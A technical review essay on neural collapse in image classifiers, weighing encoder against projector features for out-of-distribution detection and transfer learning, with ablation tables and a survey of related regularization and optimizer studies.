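*Label smoothing* changes the target probabilities for each training image. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and 100 classes, the target is 0.901 for the correct class and 0.001 for each other class. Under ordinary targets of 1 and 0, a larger logit for the correct class always lowers the loss. Under smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each other logit by $\log 901$, or about 6.8. Every image of a class then has the same ideal logits, which encourages tight clusters. Harun and colleagues use label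 smoothing to strengthen collapse in the projector and the head. Its gradients also reach the encoder, where Kornblith and colleagues' results suggest it would hurt transfer, so the entropy penalty has to counteract its effect there.

*Group normalization* replaces batch normalization in the convolutional networks. Batch normalization rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of training images, and after training it uses running averages of both. Images of new classes may have quite different averages. Group normalization computes the mean and variance for each image separately, over groups of channels (32 groups here), so it doesn't depend on the training data's averages. Harun and colleagues combine it with weight standardization, which gives each filter's weights mean 0 and variance 1.

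### The encoder against the projector

They trained five networks on ImageNet-100 for 100 epochs and tested transfer and detection at the encoder and at the projector. The eight OOD datasets were ImageNet-R, CIFAR-100, flower species, bird species, aircraft models, pet breeds, STL-10 (ten broad classes such as cats and trucks) and NINCO (64 classes chosen to be absent from ImageNet). All numbers except NC1 are percentages, and lower is better for each error. Each cell lists the encoder's result first and the projector's second.

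| Network | NC1 | Error on ImageNet-100 | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 / 0.39 | 15.5 / 12.6 | 41.85 / 66.36 | 87.62 / 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76 / 0.34 | 20.1 / 16.1 | 47.72 / 63.08 | 86.17 / 69.70 |
| ResNet34 | 0.74 / 0.25 | 17.2 / 14.5 | 50.65 / 61.60 | 85.06 / 70.52 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 / 2.75 | 33.9 / 32.0 | 52.63 / 63.53 | 90.89 / 83.16 |
| ViT-Small | 1.61 / 0.82 | 33.4 / 31.3 | 51.05 / 62.61 | 91.37 / 82.14 |

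The projector was more collapsed than the encoder in every network, and it was better at detection on average and worse at transfer. The encoder had the lower transfer error in all 40 combinations of network and dataset, and the projector had the lower FPR95 in 37 of them, with one tie.

The projector can lose nearly all of the information. On the 100 aircraft models, a linear probe on VGG17's projector had an error of 97.4%, when random guessing would give 99%. The same probe on the encoder's features had an error of 67.8%. For flowers, the errors were 64.5% at the projector and 25.1% at the encoder.

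The detection results are weaker in absolute terms. With VGG17, the flower species had the lowest FPR95 of the eight datasets, but the detector still accepted 42% of the flowers as familiar. In the flower classifier scenario, a system would therefore miss about two in five flowers before anyone could label them. Harun and colleagues measured transfer with labelled images from the whole dataset, including any that the detector would have missed, so the detection and transfer errors don't show how a complete system would perform.

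Some of the apparent misses are correct, because the detector is accepting images of classes that also appear in ImageNet-100. The pet dataset and ImageNet-100 both include boxers and Chihuahuas. STL-10 has classes for cats and dogs, and ImageNet-100 has tabby cats and about 20 breeds of dog. This overlap raises FPR95 at both the encoder and the projector, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects the individual values.

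CIFAR-100 accounts for a large part of the projector's advantage in the vision transformers. On that dataset, ViT-Tiny's FPR95 was 96.8% at the encoder and 60.8% at the projector. Averaging over only the other seven datasets reduces the projector's advantage from 7.7 points to 3.7 in ViT-Tiny and from 9.2 to 5.1 in ViT-Small. Harun and colleagues enlarge the 32×32 CIFAR images to 224×224, which makes them blurry compared with ImageNet photographs, so the projector may partly be detecting the blur. In VGG17, the advantage on the other datasets is still 18.6 points.

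NC1 also doesn't consistently track the errors across networks. ViT-Tiny's projector is less collapsed than VGG17's encoder, yet its transfer error is 22 points higher. Comparing the encoder and projector within one network removes differences between networks, but the two still differ in depth as well as collapse, and the projector also classifies the familiar images better.

### How the encoder was scored

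As with the intermediate layers, the paper doesn't explain where the encoder's logits came from. But it reports a separate ImageNet-100 error for the encoder, along with values of NC2 to NC4, which can't be computed without weight vectors and biases. The researchers must therefore have fitted a classifier head to the encoder's features, probably after the main training.

The size of the logits, and therefore the energy score, then depends on how long that head trained and what penalty was applied to its weights. The encoder's FPR95 of 87.6% in VGG17 is evidence that the energy score detects unfamiliar inputs poorly with this head. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score on the same features might do better, as it did on some of the collapsed networks of Hong Yang's group, but the paper doesn't test one.

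The transfer comparison may favour the encoder for a different reason. For convolutional layers, Harun and colleagues average each channel within each quarter of the image and give the probe all four averages. A layer with 512 channels therefore gives the probe 2,048 numbers, which also show roughly where in the image something appeared. The projector gives it only 512 numbers, with no information about position. If they used this procedure for the encoder, part of its advantage comes from the extra numbers.

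The comparison is cleaner in the vision transformers, where the probe gets the average over all image patches and the encoder and projector features are the same size, with 192 numbers in ViT-Tiny and 384 in ViT-Small. The encoder's transfer error was still lower than the projector's, by 10.9 points in ViT-Tiny and 11.6 in ViT-Small. These gaps are smaller than VGG17's 24.5 points, but a difference in feature size can't explain them.

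### Collapse by formula when classes keep arriving

Harun and colleagues motivate their design with systems that keep encountering new classes, but they train each network once, on a fixed set of classes. In *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse*, Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2026) study the harder setting where classes arrive in groups and the images of earlier groups are no longer available. Ordinary training fails there because learning new classes overwrites what the network learned about old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Collapse doesn't emerge in this setting either, so Momeni and colleagues compute a collapsed layer with a formula.

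They start from a vision transformer that other researchers pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Its feature for an image, typically 768 numbers, passes through a fixed random matrix and a nonlinear function to become a vector $z$ of 5,000 numbers. A final linear map $W$ then sends $z$ towards a target point for the image's class. If $Z$ stacks the vectors of all training images and $Y$ stacks their targets, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) gives

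$$W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

with $\lambda = 100$. Images of one class share one target, which aims at NC1, and the targets of all classes form a simplex ETF, which is NC2. The detector scores a new image by the cosine between its output and the closest target.

When new classes arrive, the old ETF targets have to move, because the cosine between any two targets is −1/9 with 10 classes and −1/19 with 20. Momeni and colleagues can recompute $W$ each time without the old images. The matrix $Z^\top Z$ is a sum over images, so they add the new images' contribution to it. $Z^\top Y$ depends on the old images only through the number of images in each class and their average $z$, so they store these. For fixed features, the result is the same as if all the images had been available at once.

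They also rotate the ETF so that its corners lie as close as possible to the existing class means, on the grounds that this makes the mapping easier to learn. In fact the rotation has no effect on the detector. Let $s$ be the $C$ outputs that the same regression would give with ordinary labels as targets, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Replacing those labels with ETF corners multiplies $s$ by the matrix of corners, and the cosine with the target of class $c$ works out to

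$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\;\frac{s_c - \bar s}{\lVert s - \bar s\,\mathbb{1}\rVert}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the outputs. The corners' orientation has dropped out. With three classes, outputs of (0.9, 0.1, 0) give a score of 0.99, and outputs of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) give 0.5. So the method amounts to an ordinary linear classifier on random features, with a score that measures how clearly one class stands out, regardless of the size of the outputs.

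Their main test keeps the pretrained features fixed and varies the layer after them. They split each dataset into 10 groups of classes and, after each group, treated the classes still to come as unfamiliar. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for a detector that uses the cosine similarity to the closest class mean or target.

| Features | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Bird species | Car models |
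|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 84.6 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 58.7 |
| After the random layer | 85.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| Mapped to the original class means | 86.3 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 69.5 |
| Mapped to a simplex ETF | 86.9 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

The gains are largest for birds and cars, where all the classes look alike. Their original means probably point in nearly the same direction, so an image's cosine with the closest mean isn't very informative, and spreading the targets out helps. This is better evidence than a comparison between layers of a trained network, because the earlier features don't change. But the regression also learns which directions separate the classes, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from tight clusters. Momeni and colleagues don't report NC1 for the output, but with 50,000 CIFAR-100 images and 5,000 random features, a linear map generally can't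 send every image exactly to its target.

The method's average AUROC over the four datasets was 82.7%, compared with 80.4% for RanPAC, an earlier method that also applies ridge regression to random features but uses ordinary labels as targets. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and the unfamiliar images came from other datasets, the average was 90.7% for the method and 90.2% for RanPAC. In that test, the plain Mahalanobis score did better on photographs of places (89.6% against 88.2%). This fits the earlier pattern, in which class geometry helps most with new classes that resemble the familiar ones.

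The system could still learn new classes despite the collapsed layer. After the last group, accuracy over all classes averaged 79.2%, two points above the next best method. Each update uses the 5,000 random features, which the formula leaves uncollapsed, to replace the collapsed layer. The design resembles that of Harun and colleagues, with diverse features below and collapsed ones on top. Momeni and colleagues don't add an entropy penalty, and they chose models pretrained without labels to avoid giving away the classes in advance. They do some training, fine-tuning small added modules on the first group of classes.

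Moving the targets is harder when the network keeps training, because its features must follow them. Wang et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, add a corner to the ETF for each new class while shifting the old corners as little as possible. To balance the movement of old classes against the fitting of new ones, they also use distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the earlier network's outputs. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) likewise treats collapse as a structure that engineers can impose on a network while its data keep changing.

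## Is the degree of collapse what produces the gains?

The projector differs from the encoder in depth as well as in collapse, so comparing the two inside one network can't show which difference matters. But Harun and colleagues also trained ordinary networks and several versions of their VGG17 with one part changed at a time. If the degree of collapse drives the results, networks with a lower NC1 at the projector should detect unfamiliar inputs better, and networks with a higher NC1 at the encoder should transfer better.

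### The gains over ordinary networks

The ordinary networks have no projector and no entropy penalty, so their last feature layer has to serve both tasks. In the table, each arrow goes from the ordinary network's value to the full method's. "Detection NC1" is measured at the projector and "transfer NC1" at the encoder, and the two are identical for an ordinary network. All other values are percentages averaged over the eight OOD datasets, and lower is better.

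| Network | FPR95 | Detection NC1 | Transfer error | Transfer NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.92 → 65.10 | 0.77 → 0.39 | 49.54 → 41.85 | 0.77 → 2.18 |
| ResNet18 | 97.40 → 69.70 | 1.11 → 0.34 | 49.42 → 47.72 | 1.11 → 1.76 |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.17 → 83.16 | 2.47 → 2.75 | 52.68 → 52.63 | 2.47 → 5.77 |

The method lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by less than one point in each case. The detection gains are large for the two convolutional networks. The transfer gains are solid only for VGG17, which improved on all eight datasets and most on flowers and aircraft. Most of ResNet18's gain comes from flowers, where the error fell from 41.4% to 31.4%. Across the other seven datasets its error fell by half a point on average, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by almost four points.

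ViT-Tiny's results are hard to reconcile with the theory for both detection and transfer. Its detection of unfamiliar images improved by seven points even though its projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network's last layer, so a lower NC1 can't explain the gain. Its transfer didn't change, even though its encoder is far less collapsed than that layer, with more than twice the NC1.

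### Ordinary networks that detect nothing

The ordinary VGG17 detects no better than chance and the ordinary ResNet18 does slightly worse, so the two largest gains start from detectors that don't work. An ordinary ResNet-18 can do much better. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) trained one on 200 ImageNet classes with a standard recipe and got an FPR95 of 46.9%, using the largest logit as the score. The energy score is a smoothed version of the largest logit. They used different familiar classes and OOD datasets, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

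Label smoothing may be one reason why the newer ImageNet networks in torchvision, a widely used model library, classify better than the older ones but detect unfamiliar inputs worse. Xiong and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 many times, adding one ingredient of the newer training recipe each time. Only label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, did much harm to detection based on the largest logit.

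Their explanation is that both techniques shrink the largest logit by a greater proportion for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the largest logit is 10 for a familiar image and 7 for an unfamiliar one. If smoothing cuts them by 40% and 10%, they end up at 6 and 6.3, and the detector wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. Cutting both by 40% would leave 6 and 4.2, which keeps them in the right order. *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where smoothing makes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

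The damage is mostly in the logits. Between the older and newer versions of a ResNet-50, FPR95 rose from 53.0% to 84.8% with the largest logit but only from 52.5% to 55.1% with the nearest-neighbour score. Xiong and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of the newer network, without smoothing or mixup, and FPR95 with the largest logit fell to 63.1%. The retraining left the features and therefore NC1 unchanged, so a logit-based detector can improve by more than 20 points without any change in collapse.

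Harun and colleagues report a smoothing value of 0.1 for all their models, which appears to include the ordinary ones. Smoothing alone can't explain the ordinary models' results, because the full method also uses it and reaches 65%. Perhaps the normalized projector limits the harm from smoothing, but this is a guess, since none of their ablations removes smoothing. An ordinary network might perform much better if it were trained without smoothing or tested with a score computed from the features.

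Harun and colleagues chose label smoothing because it tightens class clusters. If it also degrades the energy score, then it increases collapse while making the network worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Ten versions of one network

The VGG17 ablations are a better test than the ordinary networks because every version has a projector, a 512-dimensional output and the same training data. Each row of the table shows the full method with one change. The rows are ordered from the most collapsed projector to the least.

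| Version of VGG17 | Projector NC1 | FPR95 | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head frozen as a simplex ETF | 0.088 | 69.49 | 3.794 | 57.42 |
| No entropy penalty | 0.260 | 67.46 | 1.308 | 44.56 |
| Projector twice as wide inside | 0.320 | 69.73 | 2.341 | 43.33 |
| Batch instead of group normalization | 0.372 | 69.47 | 1.401 | 51.96 |
| Projector with one layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.37 | 1.673 | 45.37 |
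| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 | 2.175 | 41.85 |
| Entropy penalty twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87 | 2.861 | 42.62 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84 | 2.267 | 59.56 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 | 13.953 | 39.38 |
| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 68.93 | 1.788 | not given |

FPR95 does not rise as you read down the table, as it would if collapse drove detection. The rank correlation between projector NC1 and FPR95 over these ten networks is about 0.07, where 1 would match the theory perfectly and 0 means no relation.

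In individual rows, tighter clusters did not always come with better detection. Freezing the classifier head produced by far the tightest clusters but made detection 4.4 points worse than with the full method. That figure is an average; FPR95 fell from 48% to 26% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 42% to 73% on flowers. Removing the entropy penalty also tightened the projector's clusters, and detection got slightly worse. The version with batch normalization and the version with a one-layer projector have practically the same NC1, 0.372 and 0.375, but their FPR95 differs by 18 points.

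The second projector layer contributes more to detection than any other part, at 22 points, but barely changes NC1. In the comparison of layers, a single layer lowered NC1 sharply without helping detection. Its features are nearly the same as the encoder's, so the drop in NC1 probably comes from scaling the output to unit length, which removes differences in feature length between images of the same class.

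The projectors in the table all have an NC1 below 0.6, so they can't show whether going from, say, 2 to 0.5 helps. Each ablation also changes something besides collapse, which might mask a real benefit of collapse. But the encoders of the same ten networks cover a wider range of NC1, from 1.3 to 14, and their FPR95 stays between 86.6% and 93.9% with no visible trend. The most and least collapsed encoders have almost identical values, 90.8% and 90.6%.

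The evidence is stronger for the transfer half of the claim. Across the nine networks with a transfer error, the rank correlation with encoder NC1 is −0.28, which has the right sign but is weak for so few networks. The two worst results, from the squared-error loss and the frozen classifier head, come from encoders that are *less* collapsed than the full method's. Without those two, the correlation is −0.79. Excluding results after seeing them is bad practice, but there is a reason to treat these two separately: they are the only versions that change the loss or the head. Squared error also had the worst transfer of the nine losses tested by Kornblith's group. Among networks that share a loss and a trainable head, weaker collapse in the encoder tends to go with better transfer.

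### Which parts improve transfer?

The version with the best transfer has a trainable projector. Its encoder had a transfer error of 39.4%, against 41.9% for the full method, which freezes the projector, and was also the least collapsed by a wide margin. Harun and colleagues report only the detection side of this comparison in their main text. In their appendix, they mention that freezing the projector raises transfer error by 2.47 points, and they count this as a success because the frozen projector is supposed to hinder transfer. But the 2.47 points are the difference between the *encoders*, where transfer is supposed to be good. At the projector itself, the frozen version transfers slightly better than the trainable one (66.4% error against 67.8%). Freezing the projector therefore improves detection by 8.9 points and accuracy on the familiar classes by 2.5 points, but worsens the encoder's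 transfer by 2.5 points.

Replacing batch normalization with group normalization and weight standardization improves transfer far more than the entropy penalty does. The change in normalization lowers the transfer error by 10.11 points, from 51.96% to 41.85%, while the penalty lowers it by 2.71 points, from 44.56% to 41.85%. Each figure comes from removing one part of the full method, so the two can't be added to get a combined effect.

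Harun and colleagues interpret the benefit of group normalization as further evidence about collapse, since it raised the encoder's NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18. But the table also includes a network with group normalization and no entropy penalty, whose encoder NC1 is 1.31. That network is slightly more collapsed than the one with batch normalization, yet its transfer error is 7.4 points lower. Most of the benefit of group normalization must therefore come from something other than its effect on NC1. Harun and colleagues point out one such factor, which is that batch statistics from the training data don't suit images of new classes.

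This complicates the comparison with ordinary networks, because Harun and colleagues don't say which normalization those networks used. The full method with batch normalization has a higher transfer error than the ordinary VGG17 (52.0% against 49.5%). If the ordinary VGG17 also used batch normalization, then the projector, the entropy penalty and the method's other changes made transfer slightly worse on their own, and the 7.7-point gain depends on the change of normalization. If it used group normalization, the gain comes from the rest of the method.

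On aircraft models, the ordinary VGG17 had a transfer error of 84.1%, and the batch-normalized version of the method had 85.3%. The versions with group normalization that kept the cross-entropy loss and a trainable head had errors between 60% and 72%. This suggests that batch normalization contributes to the ordinary network's high error, but it isn't proof, because no version uses group normalization without a projector, and the ResNet18 shows no such pattern.

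The result for vision transformers is a second hint. These models normally use layer normalization, which already normalizes each image separately, so there is no batch normalization to replace. In ViT-Tiny the method therefore consists of only the entropy penalty and the projector, and its transfer gain was 0.05 points.

The entropy penalty seems to help by itself, at least in convolutional networks. Its average gain across eight datasets is 2.71 points, but over half of that comes from flowers, where the error fell by 12 points. The average gain on the other seven is 1.4 points. On NINCO the gain is 14 images out of 1,176. Doubling the penalty's weight raised the encoder's NC1 further, to 2.86, but transfer got slightly worse.

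A cleaner experiment used a VGG17 without a projector, trained on only ten ImageNet classes, and varied nothing except the weight of the penalty:

| Weight of the entropy penalty | Transfer error | Error on the ten familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.78 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 68.87 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 67.94 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 65.15 | 12.0 |
| 1.0 | 64.96 | 12.8 |

Transfer improves at every step, with most of the gain in the first. This is good evidence that spreading features out helps transfer, and the larger effect makes sense, since training on ten classes does little to make an ordinary network keep any other information. It doesn't isolate collapse as the cause, because Harun and colleagues report no NC1 values for these five networks. They do report that effective rank rose with the penalty's weight, from 2,212 to 4,815. A 512-number feature has an effective rank of at most 512, so they must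 have measured a much wider one. In a separate plot, also for a VGG17 trained on ten classes, the effective rank without the penalty is about 10. The two measurements evidently concern different features, so it is hard to say how much rank the penalty restores.

### Shared classes and single runs

A test of detecting new classes makes sense only if the classes are new. In their slides, Harun and colleagues list as a constraint that familiar and unfamiliar data have no semantic overlap. The pets and STL-10 datasets violate this constraint because ImageNet-100 includes boxers and tabby cats. ImageNet-R very probably does too, since its 200 classes and ImageNet-100's 100 come from the same list of 1,000, and two random selections of those sizes would share about 20.

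The overlap doesn't explain the gains and, if anything, makes them look smaller. Averaged over the other five datasets, the improvement in FPR95 over the ordinary network is larger for all three architectures: 33.6 points for VGG17, 32.8 for ResNet18 and 11.1 for ViT-Tiny.

A more serious weakness is that Harun and colleagues mention no repeated runs. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can vary a lot in detection, as Haas's group found with 15 initializations. Harun and colleagues' results also vary a lot by dataset. The FPR95 on flowers is 42% for the full method and 62% without L2 normalization, and that one dataset accounts for about two thirds of the benefit they credit to L2 normalization.

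The effects of the entropy penalty and L2 normalization on detection are therefore weakly supported, since they rest on differences of 2 to 4 points between single networks. The 22-point effect of the second projector layer and the 10-point effect of group normalization are probably too large to be chance. The comparisons that count against NC1 are uncertain for the same reason. Retraining every network several times could easily change the order of the rows with an FPR95 between 65% and 70%, and with it the correlation of 0.07, but the one-layer projector would very likely keep its position.

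### What holds within a network

The encoder and projector differed in the same way in nearly every version of VGG17. The projector was more collapsed in all ten versions and detected better in nine, usually by around 20 points. The exception was the version with a single projector layer. The encoder transferred better in all nine versions with a reported transfer error. The same pattern appears without the frozen ETF or the entropy penalty, so even an ordinary trainable block after the encoder can produce it.

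NC1 gives the right order within those pairs but not between networks. The last layer of the ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the full method's encoder (0.77 against 2.18), yet its FPR95 is higher (94.9% against 87.6%). Choosing the trained network with the lowest NC1 would have selected the version with the frozen classifier head, which is worse than the full method at both detection and transfer.

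Harun and colleagues concede some of this. They write that the relationship between collapse and the two tasks needs a deeper theoretical understanding, and that other ways of estimating entropy might be more robust. They compare their method only with their own ordinary networks because, they say, existing methods address changed images of familiar classes and would need major modifications. That reason is weaker for detection, where scores such as nearest neighbour work on any trained classifier. Harun and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues for the link between collapse and detection, but Haas and colleagues were more cautious about it, and do not suggest that collapse is "the sole mechanism or a comprehensive explanation" of how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs.

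## Can regularization make one feature space serve both goals?

Harun and colleagues use one layer for detection and another for transfer. Another option is to train a single set of features that collapses only partway, enough to separate unfamiliar images from the familiar classes but not so much that the features lose the information a linear probe needs. Several training choices encourage this partial collapse, but most of the researchers who studied them measured only detection or only transfer.

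### Projectors that engineers discard

In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a small trainable block between the encoder and the loss. The loss tightens classes at the block's output, which leaves the encoder's features freer to vary. After training, they discarded the block and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen encoder features for ImageNet and 13 other datasets.

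The table gives their results by the number of hidden layers in the projector. The transfer column shows average log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 75% has 1.10.

| Hidden layers | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No projector | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 1.33 |

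The first hidden layer greatly improved transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Each further layer improved transfer less and lowered accuracy by more than a point. Engineers can therefore trade accuracy against transfer by changing the projector's depth. Each row comes from a single training run, but the differences in transfer are mostly large.

The first step looks bigger against this baseline than it would in an ordinary network. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained with cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.1, and Kornblith and colleagues found that features trained with this loss transfer badly at high temperatures. Part of the projector's effect is therefore to shield the encoder from an unusually damaging loss.

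Projectors increased the average distance between ImageNet images of the same class, as one would expect if they weaken collapse. But accuracy on the 13 transfer datasets was not strongly related to the distance between images of the same class, which fits the earlier point that total spread is a poor guide to transfer. Accuracy was more closely related to the share of feature values near zero. Encoders with a smaller share transferred better, and projectors greatly reduced it. Projectors also spread the variance more evenly across the feature's dimensions.

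Sariyildiz and colleagues didn't test detection. The closest evidence comes from Harun and colleagues' VGG17 with a trainable projector, whose encoder transferred best but had an FPR95 of about 91%.

*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025), a follow-up, adds little on either goal. In a supervised test on CIFAR-100, penalizing the information that passes through the projector raised encoder accuracy on the familiar classes from 71.85% to 72.65%, and restricting the projector to ten discrete levels raised it to 72.85%.

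### Spread that keeps subclasses apart

A supervised contrastive loss pulls together the features of images that share a label and pushes apart the features of images with different labels. At its optimum, every image of a class has the same feature. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that, on 12 datasets, networks trained with this loss transfer about as well as those trained with cross-entropy. However, the networks were fine-tuned on each new dataset, and Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning hides most of the differences between losses.

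Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Perfectly Balanced* that spreading a class out is necessary for good transfer but not sufficient, because a loss that rewards only spread doesn't depend on which image goes where. Suppose a class contains two collies and two Labradors, and training spreads them over the positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. If the collies are at 0 and 1, a linear probe can separate the breeds by cutting at 1.5. If they are at 0 and 2, no single cut works, even though the spread is the same.

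They therefore make two additions to the supervised contrastive loss. The first controls how much spread there is. In its usual form, this class-conditional loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_i'/\tau)}{\exp(z_i^\top z_i'/\tau)+\sum_{j\in S_i}\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature of an image, $z_i'$ the feature of an altered copy of the same image, $S_i$ the other images of its class, and $\tau$ a temperature. With ten other images in the class, a fully collapsed class has a loss of $\log 11$, or 2.40. If the other ten features are perpendicular to $z_i$ and $\tau$ is 0.1, the loss is almost zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on this term determines the degree of spread, so it works as a dial for collapse.

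The second addition is an autoencoder for each class, a network trained to rebuild images from compressed versions called codes. Similar images tend to have similar codes, so this training favors placing the collies next to each other.

Together the two additions raised accuracy by 11.1 points in coarse-to-fine transfer, averaged over five datasets. In this test, as in the breed example, a network learns broad labels such as "dog", and a classifier on its features then has to name the subclasses. On three other datasets, the additions raised accuracy on the worst-classified subgroup of the training classes by 4.7 points. This suggests that subclass detail can help with the training classes as well as new ones, since a network that can tell a rare subgroup from a common one may also label the rare one correctly more often.

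Those are results about transfer and robustness. They leave open how well a detector would work on the same features.

### Penalties on variance and covariance

A third method penalizes the feature statistics of a whole batch. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) adds to the ordinary classification loss the penalty

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{var}} + \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{cov}}$$

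on the features that enter the last layer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its strength. The usual definitions are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}\max\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{V_{jj}}\right), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}V_{jk}^2$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the batch's features and $D$ their number of dimensions. The first term is zero when every feature dimension has a standard deviation of at least 1. The second is zero when no two dimensions are correlated.

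Neither term uses labels, so neither measures spread within classes. If all cats have the feature value +1 and all dogs have −1, the standard deviation is 1 and the variance penalty is zero, even though the classes have collapsed completely. Together, the terms resist collapse only when the layer has more dimensions than the class means can fill. With 100 classes and 512 dimensions, both terms can reach zero only if features vary within classes, in the directions that the means leave empty. With 1,000 classes, the means alone could fill all 512 dimensions.

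The idea comes from training without labels, where the danger is that every image gets the same feature. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) showed in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* that applying the penalty to a projector's output makes the features at its input pairwise independent. Independence is stronger than zero correlation. For example, a variable distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly. This is another reason to put the penalty after a projector and use the features before it.

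The supervised version is meant to make features more transferable. The extra variation could hurt a detector that uses ordinary distances, as in the earlier example with 100 diverse numbers, but that remains a prediction.

### Optimizers and weight decay

Engineers also change the degree of collapse without intending to. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two small convolutional networks on three image datasets almost 3,900 times, varying the optimizer, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They analysed the approximately 2,500 runs that reached 99% accuracy on the training images.

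Weight decay mattered most. NC1 was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without weight decay, but the best run with it reached about 0.02 in 200 epochs.

The form of weight decay matters too. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. Standard Adam uses *coupled* decay, adding it to the gradient before this rescaling. Its successor AdamW uses *decoupled* decay, shrinking the weights in a separate step.

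Zhao and colleagues track the difference with a new measure, NC0, which is proportional to the length of the sum of the head's weight vectors. Under full collapse NC0 is zero, because the weight vectors line up with the centred class means, which add up to zero.

Under SGD, the gradient never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. For example, if a network with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, one training image moves the correct class's weight vector by 0.9 units along the image's feature and the other nine by −0.1 units each, so the changes add up to zero. Weight decay then shrinks the initial sum.

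Suppose the optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplified version of Adam. The correct class moves by +1 and the other nine by −1 each, so the sum changes by −8. With decoupled decay, these changes accumulate until the shrinkage balances them, and the sum never returns to zero. Coupled decay is added to the gradient before the optimizer takes the sign, so it can eventually flip the sign and return the sum to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove this for the simplified optimizer with the features fixed in a collapsed arrangement.

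The table shows the run with the lowest NC3 for each of three optimizers.

| Optimizer | NC0 | NC1 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW doesn't produce neural collapse. But AdamW had the lowest NC1 of the three, so the classes still formed tight clusters. The head and the features failed to align. That run also used a weight decay of 5, a hundred times Adam's. In a comparison with more conventional settings, AdamW's NC1 was 0.20 and Adam's was 0.04.

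For a network trained with AdamW, arguments that rest on tight clusters can therefore still hold, but those that rest on NC3 may not. For example, if the weight vectors don't sum to zero, they share a common component $m$, which adds the same amount $\langle m, h\rangle$ to every logit. This shifts the energy score but not the softmax probabilities, so two images with identical probabilities could differ by several points of energy for a reason unrelated to their classes. Zhao and colleagues ran no detection or transfer tests, so the size of this effect on real detectors is unknown.

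Zhao and colleagues also criticize Harun and colleagues for claiming that AdamW leads to collapse when their NC3 values were around 0.5. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the 0.49 in their own table, but the two numbers come from different formulas. Harun and colleagues multiply the weights by the class means and compare the product with a simplex ETF, while Zhao and colleagues subtract the normalized class means from the normalized weights. The criticism also doesn't affect the comparison of encoder and projector, which rests on NC1.

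One of their smaller experiments suggests a cleaner way to study both goals. In a network trained on MNIST, they kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and moved it gradually from decoupled to coupled. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly while validation accuracy barely changed. Researchers could run detection and transfer tests along such a series while holding the architecture, layer and loss fixed. Vision transformers may behave less neatly. In preliminary runs on CIFAR-10, NC0 rose and then fell as weight decay increased, with both Adam and AdamW.

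### Matching the detector to the features

All these methods change the features. Two large comparisons suggest that the choice of detector deserves as much attention.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, against eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe (rank correlation 0.38), and then declined very slightly (−0.08). Most of the lower-accuracy networks, where detection was improving, had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

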